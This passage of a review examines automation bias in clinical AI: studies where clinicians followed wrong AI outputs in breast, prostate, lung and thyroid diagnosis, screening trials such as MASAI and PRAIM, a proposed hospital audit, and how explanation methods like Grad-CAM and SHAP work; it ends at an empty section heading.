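In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases as text reports without images, and two radiologists checked them. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, the kind of output a risk model gives, with a short interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the findings and one with an estimate 33 to 80 points away from the first. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

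| Residents | Decision | Correct with a fitting estimate | Correct with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The two columns cover the same cases, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, as it might in the Dratsch experiment. But without an unaided arm, we can't tell how much of the gap is harm from the wrong estimates. On malignant cases, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time with a fitting estimate and 48% of the time with a wrong one. Even with a fitting estimate, they put only 44% of those cases in the right BI-RADS group, so they probably relied on the percentage to choose the next step. Part of the 44-point gap is therefore the loss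 of that help, and the rest is harm from the wrong estimate.

The ambiguity matters less for the advanced residents. If they were almost equally accurate on the same cases with right and wrong estimates, the estimates can't have influenced them much in either direction. They also recognised the wrong estimates, giving them a median trust rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the early-stage residents.

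When the AI's percentage estimate was wrong but residents had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still picked the AI's wrong next step 19.4% of the time. A study that records only the category would miss these errors, although the next step is what affects the patient.

The experiment may have made the wrong estimates easier to spot than they would be in a clinic. A written report already describes what the image shows, so a resident who has learned that a spiculated mass is suspicious can see that an estimate of 8% doesn't fit. Someone reading the mammogram has to notice the spiculation first. The researchers also asked residents to rate their trust in the estimate for every case, which could have prompted them to question it. The residents answered online without supervision, so some may also have looked things up or taken longer than a busy clinic allows.

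Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate and visual explanations of it. For half of the images in each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

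The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories use these estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test, and the study took 25% as the cut-off. The experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of 560 readings. More of these switches introduced a mistake (38) than corrected one (29), and the 38 wrong switches give the 7% automation-bias rate. Some of the switches may have been chance, since a person's estimates for a sample near 25% can easily fall on different sides of the cut-off when made two weeks apart.

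The experts made 19 harmful switches under the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues argue that it made them worse, because the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 readings in each group and a wide spread in both, that gap could easily be chance. There is better evidence from the full set of readings, where the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it). This increase was statistically significant but small, which makes time pressure a plausible cause of over-alignment with a small measured effect. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that the pressure in real clinics comes from a high caseload, not a clock on the screen.

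### Radiologists who kept their own answer

Not every experiment finds that clinicians defer too much. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists whether 75 men had clinically significant prostate cancer, which biopsies had already confirmed or ruled out. The radiologists judged each MRI scan alone, saw the model's answer with an outline of any tumour it had found, and then gave a final answer. The researchers planted no errors in the model's answers. The model was right on 69.3% of the scans, the radiologists alone on 63.2%, and the radiologists with the model on 66.2%.

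Each radiologist disagreed with the model on about 23 scans and changed their mind on fewer than five of them, or 20.4%. When they overruled the model, they were right only 44.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues reasonably call this under-reliance, but deferring to the model on all 18 or so of the scans where they overruled it would have given each radiologist only about two more right answers out of 75.

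Several differences between the studies might explain why these radiologists were so much less swayed than the ones in Milan. They had to change a "no" to a "yes" or the reverse, which is a bigger step than moving one BI-RADS category. The type of scan and the way the model displayed its answer also differed. Only an experiment that varies these features one at a time could show which of them mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, a review of research on advanced AI, likewise concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

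AI may influence a clinician even when she keeps her answer. Atman and colleagues cite a study in which ten radiology residents graded mammograms alone and then with AI. The software changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings but changed the residents' confidence in 19.2%, raising it far more often than lowering it. When only their confidence changed, residents usually attributed this to trust in the software, not to anything they found when they looked again. The pathology experts were also more confident with the AI than without it, and Rosbach and colleagues found that those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. That is a correlation, so reliance could have raised confidence instead. Either way, a radiologist who has become more confident in a wrong answer is less likely to ask a colleague to check it.

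### How much the planted errors matter

These experiments contained far more wrong outputs than a good tool would produce in a clinic:

| Experiment | Share of outputs that were wrong | Source of the errors | Same readers tested unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Dratsch | 30% after the first ten | Invented by researchers | No |
| Mammograms, Milan | At least 30% | Mostly real outputs moved by one category | Yes |
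| Mammograms with eye-tracking | 47% | Real, in selected cases | Yes |
| Written breast cases, Ankara | 50% | Invented by researchers | No |
| Tumour-cell percentages | About half had substantial errors | Real | Yes |
| Prostate MRI | 31% | Real | Yes |

Frequent errors in a test probably make participants warier than they would be in a clinic, but participants may also put in less effort than they would with a patient, since a wrong answer harms nobody. It therefore isn't obvious which way the test setting distorts the results.

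The lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues gives a rough check on the effect of planting errors, because its model was wrong in only 2.3% of readings. The pathologists still gave up at least 31% of the correct diagnoses they could have lost, which is close to the Milan figure. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks differ and the trial's figure rests on only 12 readings, but it gives no sign that the planted errors created the problem.

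The model's error rate matters much more for the total harm. In the lung trial, pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and changed a right one to a wrong one in only 32, but a less accurate model would have made that ratio worse. A hospital therefore has to multiply the rate from a planted-error experiment by its own tool's error rate to know how many patients are affected.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

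Clinicians might stop deferring too much, or too little, if they found out when the AI was wrong. Chen and colleagues tested one form of this feedback at least a month after the first round, by showing each radiologist their own accuracy, the model's accuracy and how their changes of mind had turned out. The radiologists then read 100 scans with the model's answer displayed from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their accuracy with the model was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it. The second round differed in both the feedback and the timing of the answer, so the effect of one may have cancelled out the effect of the other.

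*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians on an invented disease rather than cancer. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients and decided whether to treat each one with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

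| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 89.3% / 55.7% | 78.3% / 36.8% |
| Average rating, "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 outcomes. Those who thought the AI was more reliable or had a more positive attitude towards AI didn't follow the labels significantly more than the others.

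Part of the reason is that the physicians' own choices shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, they treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. Comparing the two groups therefore made the AI seem right. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

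The evidence physicians saw was also weaker than it looks. A typical physician in the first experiment saw about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, so few that the recovery rates could differ by as much as 28 points by chance. A physician who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably have still trusted it somewhat at the end, and the two average ratings differed by only about 18 points. The second experiment's ratings are harder to defend this way. Across both groups, a physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered equally often. That was enough to rule out a large benefit, yet the physicians rated the useless drug at 68 and 47.

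The same problem arises in cancer care, where doctors rarely biopsy a patient whom the software has cleared. They soon learn whether a flagged patient has cancer, but may not learn about a cancer the software missed for years. A radiologist who sends women for biopsy only when the software flags them will therefore see plenty of evidence that its flags are sometimes right and almost none about the cancers it misses. More feedback of this kind wouldn't correct the radiologist's deference to the software, and might strengthen it.

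Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors in practice have histories, symptoms and scans to judge by, while these physicians had only a label. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and many probably assumed it had. The experiments had no comparison group of physicians who saw the same labels from another source, or who saw none. In an earlier version with members of the public, the researchers didn't attribute the labels to an AI, and participants made the same mistakes.

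### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

That earlier result suggests an objection to this line of research. Wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so if doctors give more wrong answers after receiving wrong advice, the effect may not be specific to automation.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Do as AI say*. They showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor received six correct pieces of advice and two wrong ones. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% more. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy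 among either the radiologists or the other doctors.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but they relied on it just as much. Surveys of how much clinicians trust a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether they follow its advice.

Gaube and colleagues also describe 28% of the radiologists as susceptible because they got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong. Another 28% got both right. These results are weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently easier to mislead. The figures imply that the radiologists were right about half the time when the advice was wrong. If each of them had had the same even chance on each case, about a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right. A hospital that used a two-case test to identify susceptible radiologists would mostly be picking at random.

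Qazi and colleagues tested a newer tool, ChatGPT-4o, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, into two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unchanged, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap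 on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial is good evidence that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have taken a course in AI. It doesn't show automation bias in the strict sense, because no group worked without the AI, and none got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. On three cases, the error group received bad advice instead of good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the loss of help with the harm from the errors, as in the Dratsch and Ankara experiments.

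The objection is therefore stronger against the name "automation bias" than against the concern itself, since a missed cancer harms the patient just as much if the doctor would also have believed a colleague. But the objection does change which remedies look promising. If doctors over-rely on any advice they can't check, giving them a way to check it will probably help more than warning them about machines. And even if each doctor responds to a machine exactly as to a colleague, the machine's bad advice can reach many more patients, because every hospital that uses the same software can receive the same wrong answer about the same kind of tumour.

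The Gaube experiment changed the adviser's label but not its track record, so it didn't test whether seeing a tool be right many times leads doctors to trust it in a way that a label alone cannot. To test this, researchers would have to give doctors a long run of equally good advice from either a machine or a person, followed by the same mistake.

### What experience protects against

When the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians usually did better than less experienced ones. They may be less inclined to follow bad advice, or they may make fewer mistakes of their own. The Dratsch and Ankara experiments can't separate these explanations. Atman and colleagues counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, and found that advanced residents had about a tenth of the odds of giving one. But early-stage residents would have given more wrong answers than advanced residents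 even without AI, and some would have matched the suggestion by chance.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study outside cancer, does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for weak spots in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI, and in some cases the AI had marked a normal vessel. The inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Since the two groups did equally well on these cases without the AI, the very experienced readers seem to have resisted the bad advice, though each group had only three readers.

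In other studies, experience protected clinicians only partly. In Milan, the two least experienced radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 41.7% of cases where they saw it first, compared with 30% for the two most experienced, a difference of seven readings out of 60. Among the pathology experts, estimated reliance was about 0.18 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for those with over 15 years' experience than for those with under five. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years, so the estimate depends mostly on differences among people who were already well trained.

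The overall pattern may depend on how easily clinicians could check the advice. Years of practice don't explain it. The advanced residents in Ankara had at most five years of training and barely reacted to wrong percentages, while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The residents could compare a percentage with findings that were already written down, and the aneurysm readers could look at the marked vessel and recognise it as normal. Experience helps a good deal in such cases because the clinician knows what to look for and where.

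Experience seems to help much less when the AI gives the clinician nothing to inspect. The readers in the eye-tracking study had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had practised for more than ten years on average, but they couldn't use their medical knowledge to judge whether the labels were right. A hospital that lets only its senior radiologists use a detection tool should therefore expect them to reject many of the tool's false marks, but shouldn't count on them to find the cancers the tool misses.

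## Checking for deference in routine care

A hospital that uses a detection tool rarely knows how often its radiologists make mistakes by following it, because routine records usually don't show whether cleared patients had cancer or what the radiologist would have concluded without the tool.

Missed breast cancers can take years to surface, and thyroid clinics also have trouble learning which cancers they missed. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, point out that most patients with nodules never have surgery and those who do are a selected group. A clinic that checks its tool only against surgical results therefore learns little about the patients it reassured.

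A screening report contains only the final grade, so if the radiologist saw the software's score before choosing that grade, there is no earlier grade to compare it with.

### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

Interval cancers are tumours found between screening rounds, after a clear result. They are the most direct evidence that screening missed something, but they take years to collect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography software, used 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 British mammograms. The review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found that two of six studies of AI error rates counted only cancers found at screening, so they classed women whose cancers the original readers had missed as healthy.

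Some tumours grow after the exam, so an interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone misread the mammogram. Google's software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in the British study, which suggests that at least some had left visible signs on the mammogram.

The best data on interval cancers in AI-supported breast screening come from the Swedish MASAI trial. The software sent exams it rated low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to one reader instead of the usual two.

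The overall results favoured the software. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists using it found more cancers, with 44% less reading work and no significant increase in false alarms. Sánchez gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Interval cancers were no more frequent with the software. With these cancers counted as misses, sensitivity was about 74% without the software and 81% with it.

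Even so, the radiologists could have missed cancers with the software that they would have found without it. These invented figures for 1,000 cancers produce roughly the same sensitivities as MASAI:

| | Cancers | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the cancer | 800 | 620 | 735 |
| Software misses the cancer | 200 | 120 | 70 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **740** | **805** |

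With the software, radiologists find 115 more of the cancers it flags but 50 fewer of those it misses. The net gain of 65 raises sensitivity and reduces interval cancers, but the 50 women whose cancers would have been found without the software are worse off. MASAI's totals are equally consistent with no women being harmed in this way.

To tell the difference, researchers could run the software on the comparison group's stored mammograms and identify the cancers it would have missed. They could then check whether radiologists found a larger share of such cancers in that group than in the AI group. A clear gap could arise because radiologists deferred to the software, but it could also arise because most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, which left no colleague to catch an ordinary mistake.

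### What the German prompt logs recorded

Software logs can give evidence closer to individual decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each exam, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI made by the company Vara. An exam was placed in the AI group if at least one of the two used the viewer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group.

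The viewer had a "safety net" for exams that the software rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these exams unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject it. Because the warning came after she had made a decision, the log recorded both her first judgement and her response to the warning.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The sites recalled 541 of the women, of whom 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

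An acceptance rate of 48% could be too high, too low or about right. Only 19% of the accepted warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, but accepting one led first to a discussion among colleagues, which takes little effort compared with the benefit of finding a tumour. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer. If 2% of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct, the radiologists wrongly dismissed about 23 tumours. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up.

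The safety net also records only one kind of deference, in which the software makes a radiologist more suspicious. The log is much less useful for detecting the more dangerous kind, in which the software makes a radiologist less suspicious. The software tagged 59% of exams in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the exam. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that such tags may exploit automation bias, which could help reduce false alarms. The same bias could also lead radiologists to overlook a cancer.

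Their figures allow a rough check, because the software also assessed the exams in the comparison group:

| Exams the software tagged "normal" | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these exams little more than half as often, as would be expected if they were deferring to the tag. But deference should also have led them to recall fewer women, and they recalled slightly more.

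With only 45 cancers in total, the gap could be chance. The groups also differed because some radiologists read the "normal" exams in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest. Radiologists may also have seen the tags for some exams in the comparison group. Interval cancers will be more informative. If the tags made radiologists miss tumours, more interval cancers should eventually appear among tagged women in the AI group than among tagged women in the comparison group, after allowing for the differences between the groups.

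Reading times are also ambiguous. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor a warning. They may have been careless with the tagged exams, or those exams may have been easier. The researchers couldn't time readings without the AI viewer, so there is no unaided reading time to compare with the 16 seconds.

### Watching radiologists disagree with the software

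Someone has to watch radiologists work to learn why they accept or reject an output, because logs don't record the reasons. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months from January 2019 in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. They studied 40 radiologists and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses.

One department looked for lung cancer on CT scans, another looked for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. In all three, the radiologists formed an opinion before looking at the software's result. The result usually differed from their opinion and came without an explanation, which left them less certain.

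When the software marked a spot that the lung radiologists had not considered a nodule, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. This often changed their minds. One doctor faced with three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

The breast radiologists usually glanced at the marked area and dismissed it as a false positive. If an area worried them and the software hadn't marked it, they weren't reassured. Answers such as "11 years 8 months" puzzled the bone-age radiologists because they reported ages in whole years. They looked again at the same X-ray and textbook pictures, and rarely changed their estimate.

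Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The first is that the software didn't always help with what the radiologists were unsure about. The lung radiologists worried about overlooking nodules, and the software pointed to possible ones. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark on the image didn't help much with that. The bone-age radiologists had felt fairly confident until they saw the software's answer.

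Time pressure was another likely reason, since the breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. The last likely reason was how much material the radiologists had for checking an output. A CT scan offers many more views than a single X-ray of a hand. This fits the experiments with wrong advice, in which experienced clinicians resisted errors best when they had something to inspect. But three departments are too few to separate these reasons, and the lung radiologists were also under pressure to work quickly. Attitudes to AI don't seem to explain the pattern, because all three departments were positive about adopting it.

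The study found little sign of radiologists following the software blindly. The breast department seems more likely to have relied on it too little, but this is uncertain because the researchers couldn't follow patients long enough to learn whether the radiologists or the software was right. For the same reason, we don't know whether the lung radiologists' diagnoses improved when they changed their minds. Careful checking makes a good decision more likely, but a radiologist can examine a false mark at length and still wrongly accept it.

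The lung radiologists may have been most at risk of relying too much on the software when it agreed with them. One said that when neither she nor the software found a nodule, she felt "very comfortable" reporting that there was none. That confidence is reasonable if the software tends to catch what she misses, but not if both miss the same faint nodules. When the software's results wouldn't load, another radiologist put the case aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly finishing it without them.

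*Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) describes a similar dependence in more recent interviews with 18 people working in cancer care and one AI developer, most of them in Sweden. Some described colleagues who had started out sceptical of AI and later felt uneasy when it hadn't also reviewed an exam. A few had already noticed automation bias. One said that when the AI has pointed to something, some reviewers "just buy the AI's decision" instead of trusting their own assessment. Participants attributed this partly to trust and partly to how easy it is to click and move on.

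The interviews show that people in the field recognise the behaviour, but not how common it is. Khumalo and Alaqra approached 135 people to get 19 participants, and those with a strong interest in AI were probably more likely to agree to take part. People also tend to notice deference more readily in a colleague than in themselves. A colleague who accepts the AI's finding may be right to do so, and an onlooker can rarely judge this on the spot.

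### Recording each decision with a live patient

*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI changed a right decision to a wrong one with patients in the room. Neither the interviews nor the field study had measured how often this happened. At a Copenhagen hospital, 20 medical students and doctors each scanned the same five people with thyroid nodules, one of which was cancerous. They graded each nodule before and after running Samsung's S-Detect software on an image they had chosen. The researchers used each grade and the nodule's size to work out whether the participant was in effect recommending a biopsy, and compared that with the view of three experts.

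Of 90 recommendations with complete data, 11 changed after the participant saw the software's answer. Four went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Overall accuracy went from about 70% to 69%, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have seen little effect. Students made seven of the 11 changes and the experienced doctors made one.

The split of seven harmful changes to four helpful ones could easily be chance, and all the changes involved the same five patients, so it doesn't show that the software does more harm than good. Hospitals can learn more from the source of the wrong outputs. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who was using it, because each person chose which image to give it. It recognised the cancerous nodule as malignant in only 15% of attempts. A clinician who selects a poor image may be misled by an error she helped to cause,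 and an auditor who sees only the software's answer won't discover this.

A correct output can also lead to a wrong decision. S-Detect labels a nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", but the doctor has to decide whether to biopsy it. The experts recommended a biopsy for four of the five patients, although only one had cancer. Someone who saw a correct "possibly benign" label and dropped a biopsy that the guidelines called for would have decided wrongly. An audit should therefore compare the final decision with the guidelines as well as with the eventual diagnosis.

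### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also get worse at working without AI. The main evidence is a 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by about a fifth after their centres introduced AI.

The fall can't be over-alignment, because the doctors had no output to follow. Loss of skill means that a clinician's own judgement has become less reliable, and a radiologist can have either problem without the other. She might read mammograms as well as ever on her own but still record the software's grade when it contradicts hers. Or she might read them less well than before but give the software the right amount of weight.

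As a clinician's own judgement gets worse, she should give more weight to the software's output, so deference that was once over-alignment can become appropriate reliance. Patients are no safer, because she is less able to catch the software's mistakes. A hospital that measured only deference could miss her loss of skill.

The before-and-after design had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so a change in staffing, workload or patients could also explain the lower detection rate. Adenomas become more common with age, for example, so a somewhat younger group of patients would have fewer. The later figure also covers only procedures done without AI at centres that had it. If doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas.

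Even if introducing AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively for a while when the boxes are gone, and recover within a few days. Three months of data can't distinguish that from a lasting decline. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen times in different centres and repeatedly test the same doctors without it. The study would also have to be repeated in radiology, since searching a bowel with a moving camera is a different task from reading a mammogram.

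That evidence doesn't exist yet, but the people Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed were worried enough to suggest that clinicians regularly do some of their work without AI, and that younger doctors redo by hand some of the work AI has done for them.

### An audit for a hospital

A breast-screening service could check for harmful deference as follows. The same approach would work for other cancers with different follow-up periods.

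1. For every exam, keep the software's output, its version and threshold, the images it analysed, the time the radiologist first saw the output, and her final decision. The version matters because software changes. Vara's had ten updates during PRAIM, three of which replaced the AI models, and Google's needed new thresholds when British hospitals installed it.

2. On a random one in 20 exams, hide the output until the radiologist has entered a grade, then show it and let her change her mind. This provides the first judgement that ordinary records lack, and no patient loses the benefit of the software. Li and Wang recommend recording the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from correct to incorrect as well as the reverse.

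3. Follow every woman until at least her next screening round, including those whom both the software and the radiologist cleared, and link her record to biopsy results and the cancer registry.

4. Collect all the cancers that the software failed to flag, whether a radiologist found them at screening or they appeared later. Then run the current software on stored mammograms from before its introduction, and collect the cancers it would have missed.

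5. Compare the share of these cancers that radiologists caught before and after the software arrived. If the service has also gone from two readers to one, use only the first reader's decisions from the earlier period.

A fall in that share should cause concern, even if the service is finding more cancers overall. In the invented example above, it drops from 60% to 35%. The random sample helps to explain a fall. If radiologists' first grades are as accurate as before but they abandon correct ones after seeing the output, they are deferring too much. If the first grades have become less accurate, a loss of skill or less careful reading is more likely.

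Most hospitals will need to pool their data. At MASAI's rates, a service that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 160 cancers, and software that missed one in five would miss about 32. With one year of data on each side, even a drop from 60% to 35% would be only just distinguishable from chance. The random sample would contain one or two of those 32 cancers a year, so interpreting its first grades would take several years of data from several hospitals. A single hospital can start with individual cases. A radiologist who hasn't seen the software's output can reread each cancer the software missed, mixed in with normal exams so that she doesn't know which is which.

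## Choosing explanations for clinicians

When an audit finds that radiologists abandon correct grades after seeing the software's output, a common proposal is to add an explanation of how the software reached that output. This reduces over-alignment only if the explanation helps clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. If it makes every output more convincing, they will follow more of the wrong ones. In most trials so far, explanations changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, and some kinds made people more likely to follow wrong advice.

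### What each kind of explanation contains

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a common method called Grad-CAM to make heat maps of chest X-rays. Grad-CAM uses one of the last layers of a neural network, which holds many coarse maps of the image. It weights each map by how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on it, adds the weighted maps together and stretches the result over the image. The maps in this study were 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covered about 2% of the X-ray. Another method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image, measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results.

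A heat map can show that a model relies on something irrelevant, such as a ruler beside a mole, but it doesn't show what the model detected in the coloured area. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem the interpretability gap. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will probably assume that the model used that feature, but she can't be sure.

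Chanda and colleagues built a model that explains its diagnoses with named visual features. To train it, fourteen dermatologists labelled the established diagnostic features in 3,611 images of moles and melanomas and marked where each one appeared. The model predicts which features are present and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The clinician sees a list of those features, each outlined on the image.

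Software can also retrieve similar cases. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software picks the training images whose numbers are closest to the patient's. A radiologist could then compare a lung nodule with several that doctors have already biopsied and see what those turned out to be. However, the images may match because of something she doesn't notice, such as the type of scanner, and even a close match can have a different disease.

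A large language model can write out its reasoning. It generates text piece by piece, based on the case and the text so far, so reasoning written before the diagnosis can influence the diagnosis, though it may still omit what mattered most. Reasoning written afterwards can only justify the diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues' model predicted a finding first, then generated an explanation in the style of the radiology reports it had learned from.

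### Dividing up a risk score

Feature attribution suits models that work from a list of inputs, such as age, family history and nodule size. It divides the score among them. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a simple model estimates the risk that a lung nodule is cancerous from its size and its edge:

| Inputs supplied | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
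| Neither (the average patient) | 4% |
| The nodule is large | 10% |
| The edge is spiky | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

How much each input contributes depends on which comes first. If size comes first, it adds 6 points and the edge then adds 20. If the edge comes first, it adds 8 and size then adds 18. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

size = (6 + 18) ÷ 2 = 12 points

edge = (20 + 8) ÷ 2 = 14 points

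They add up to exactly 26 points, the gap between this patient's 30% and the average patient's 4%. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually estimates the average. It also has to fill in each missing input, usually with values from other patients, so the result depends on which patients it uses.

A clinician can easily misread these values. "Size: +12" seems to mean that the risk would be 18% without the information about size, but the table gives 12%. The values also add up to the score even when the score is wrong. If the software has mistaken a blurred edge for a spiky one, the edge still gets its 14 points. The explanation may help here, because a radiologist who can see that the edge is smooth then knows which input to correct.

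### Convincing explanations can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Kayser and colleagues distinguish both from correctness, which is how much of the explanation is clinically true. Suppose a network diagnoses melanoma because of a surgeon's ink marks on the skin. A heat map that highlights the ink is faithful but implausible. A text that mentions the mole's irregular border may be plausible and correct, yet unfaithful.

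Clinicians can't always tell whether a prediction is correct from how plausible a faithful explanation looks. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, a study of brain tumours, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 heat-map methods and chose SmoothGrad as the most faithful to their model. Neurosurgeons then rated from 0 to 10 how closely each map matched their own judgement. One map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction averaged 6.7. A surgeon who accepted predictions only when the map looked sensible could have rejected the correct prediction and accepted the incorrect one.

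Explanation methods can produce plausible, reassuring results even for untrained models, according to an experiment cited in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025).

### Trials on tumour images

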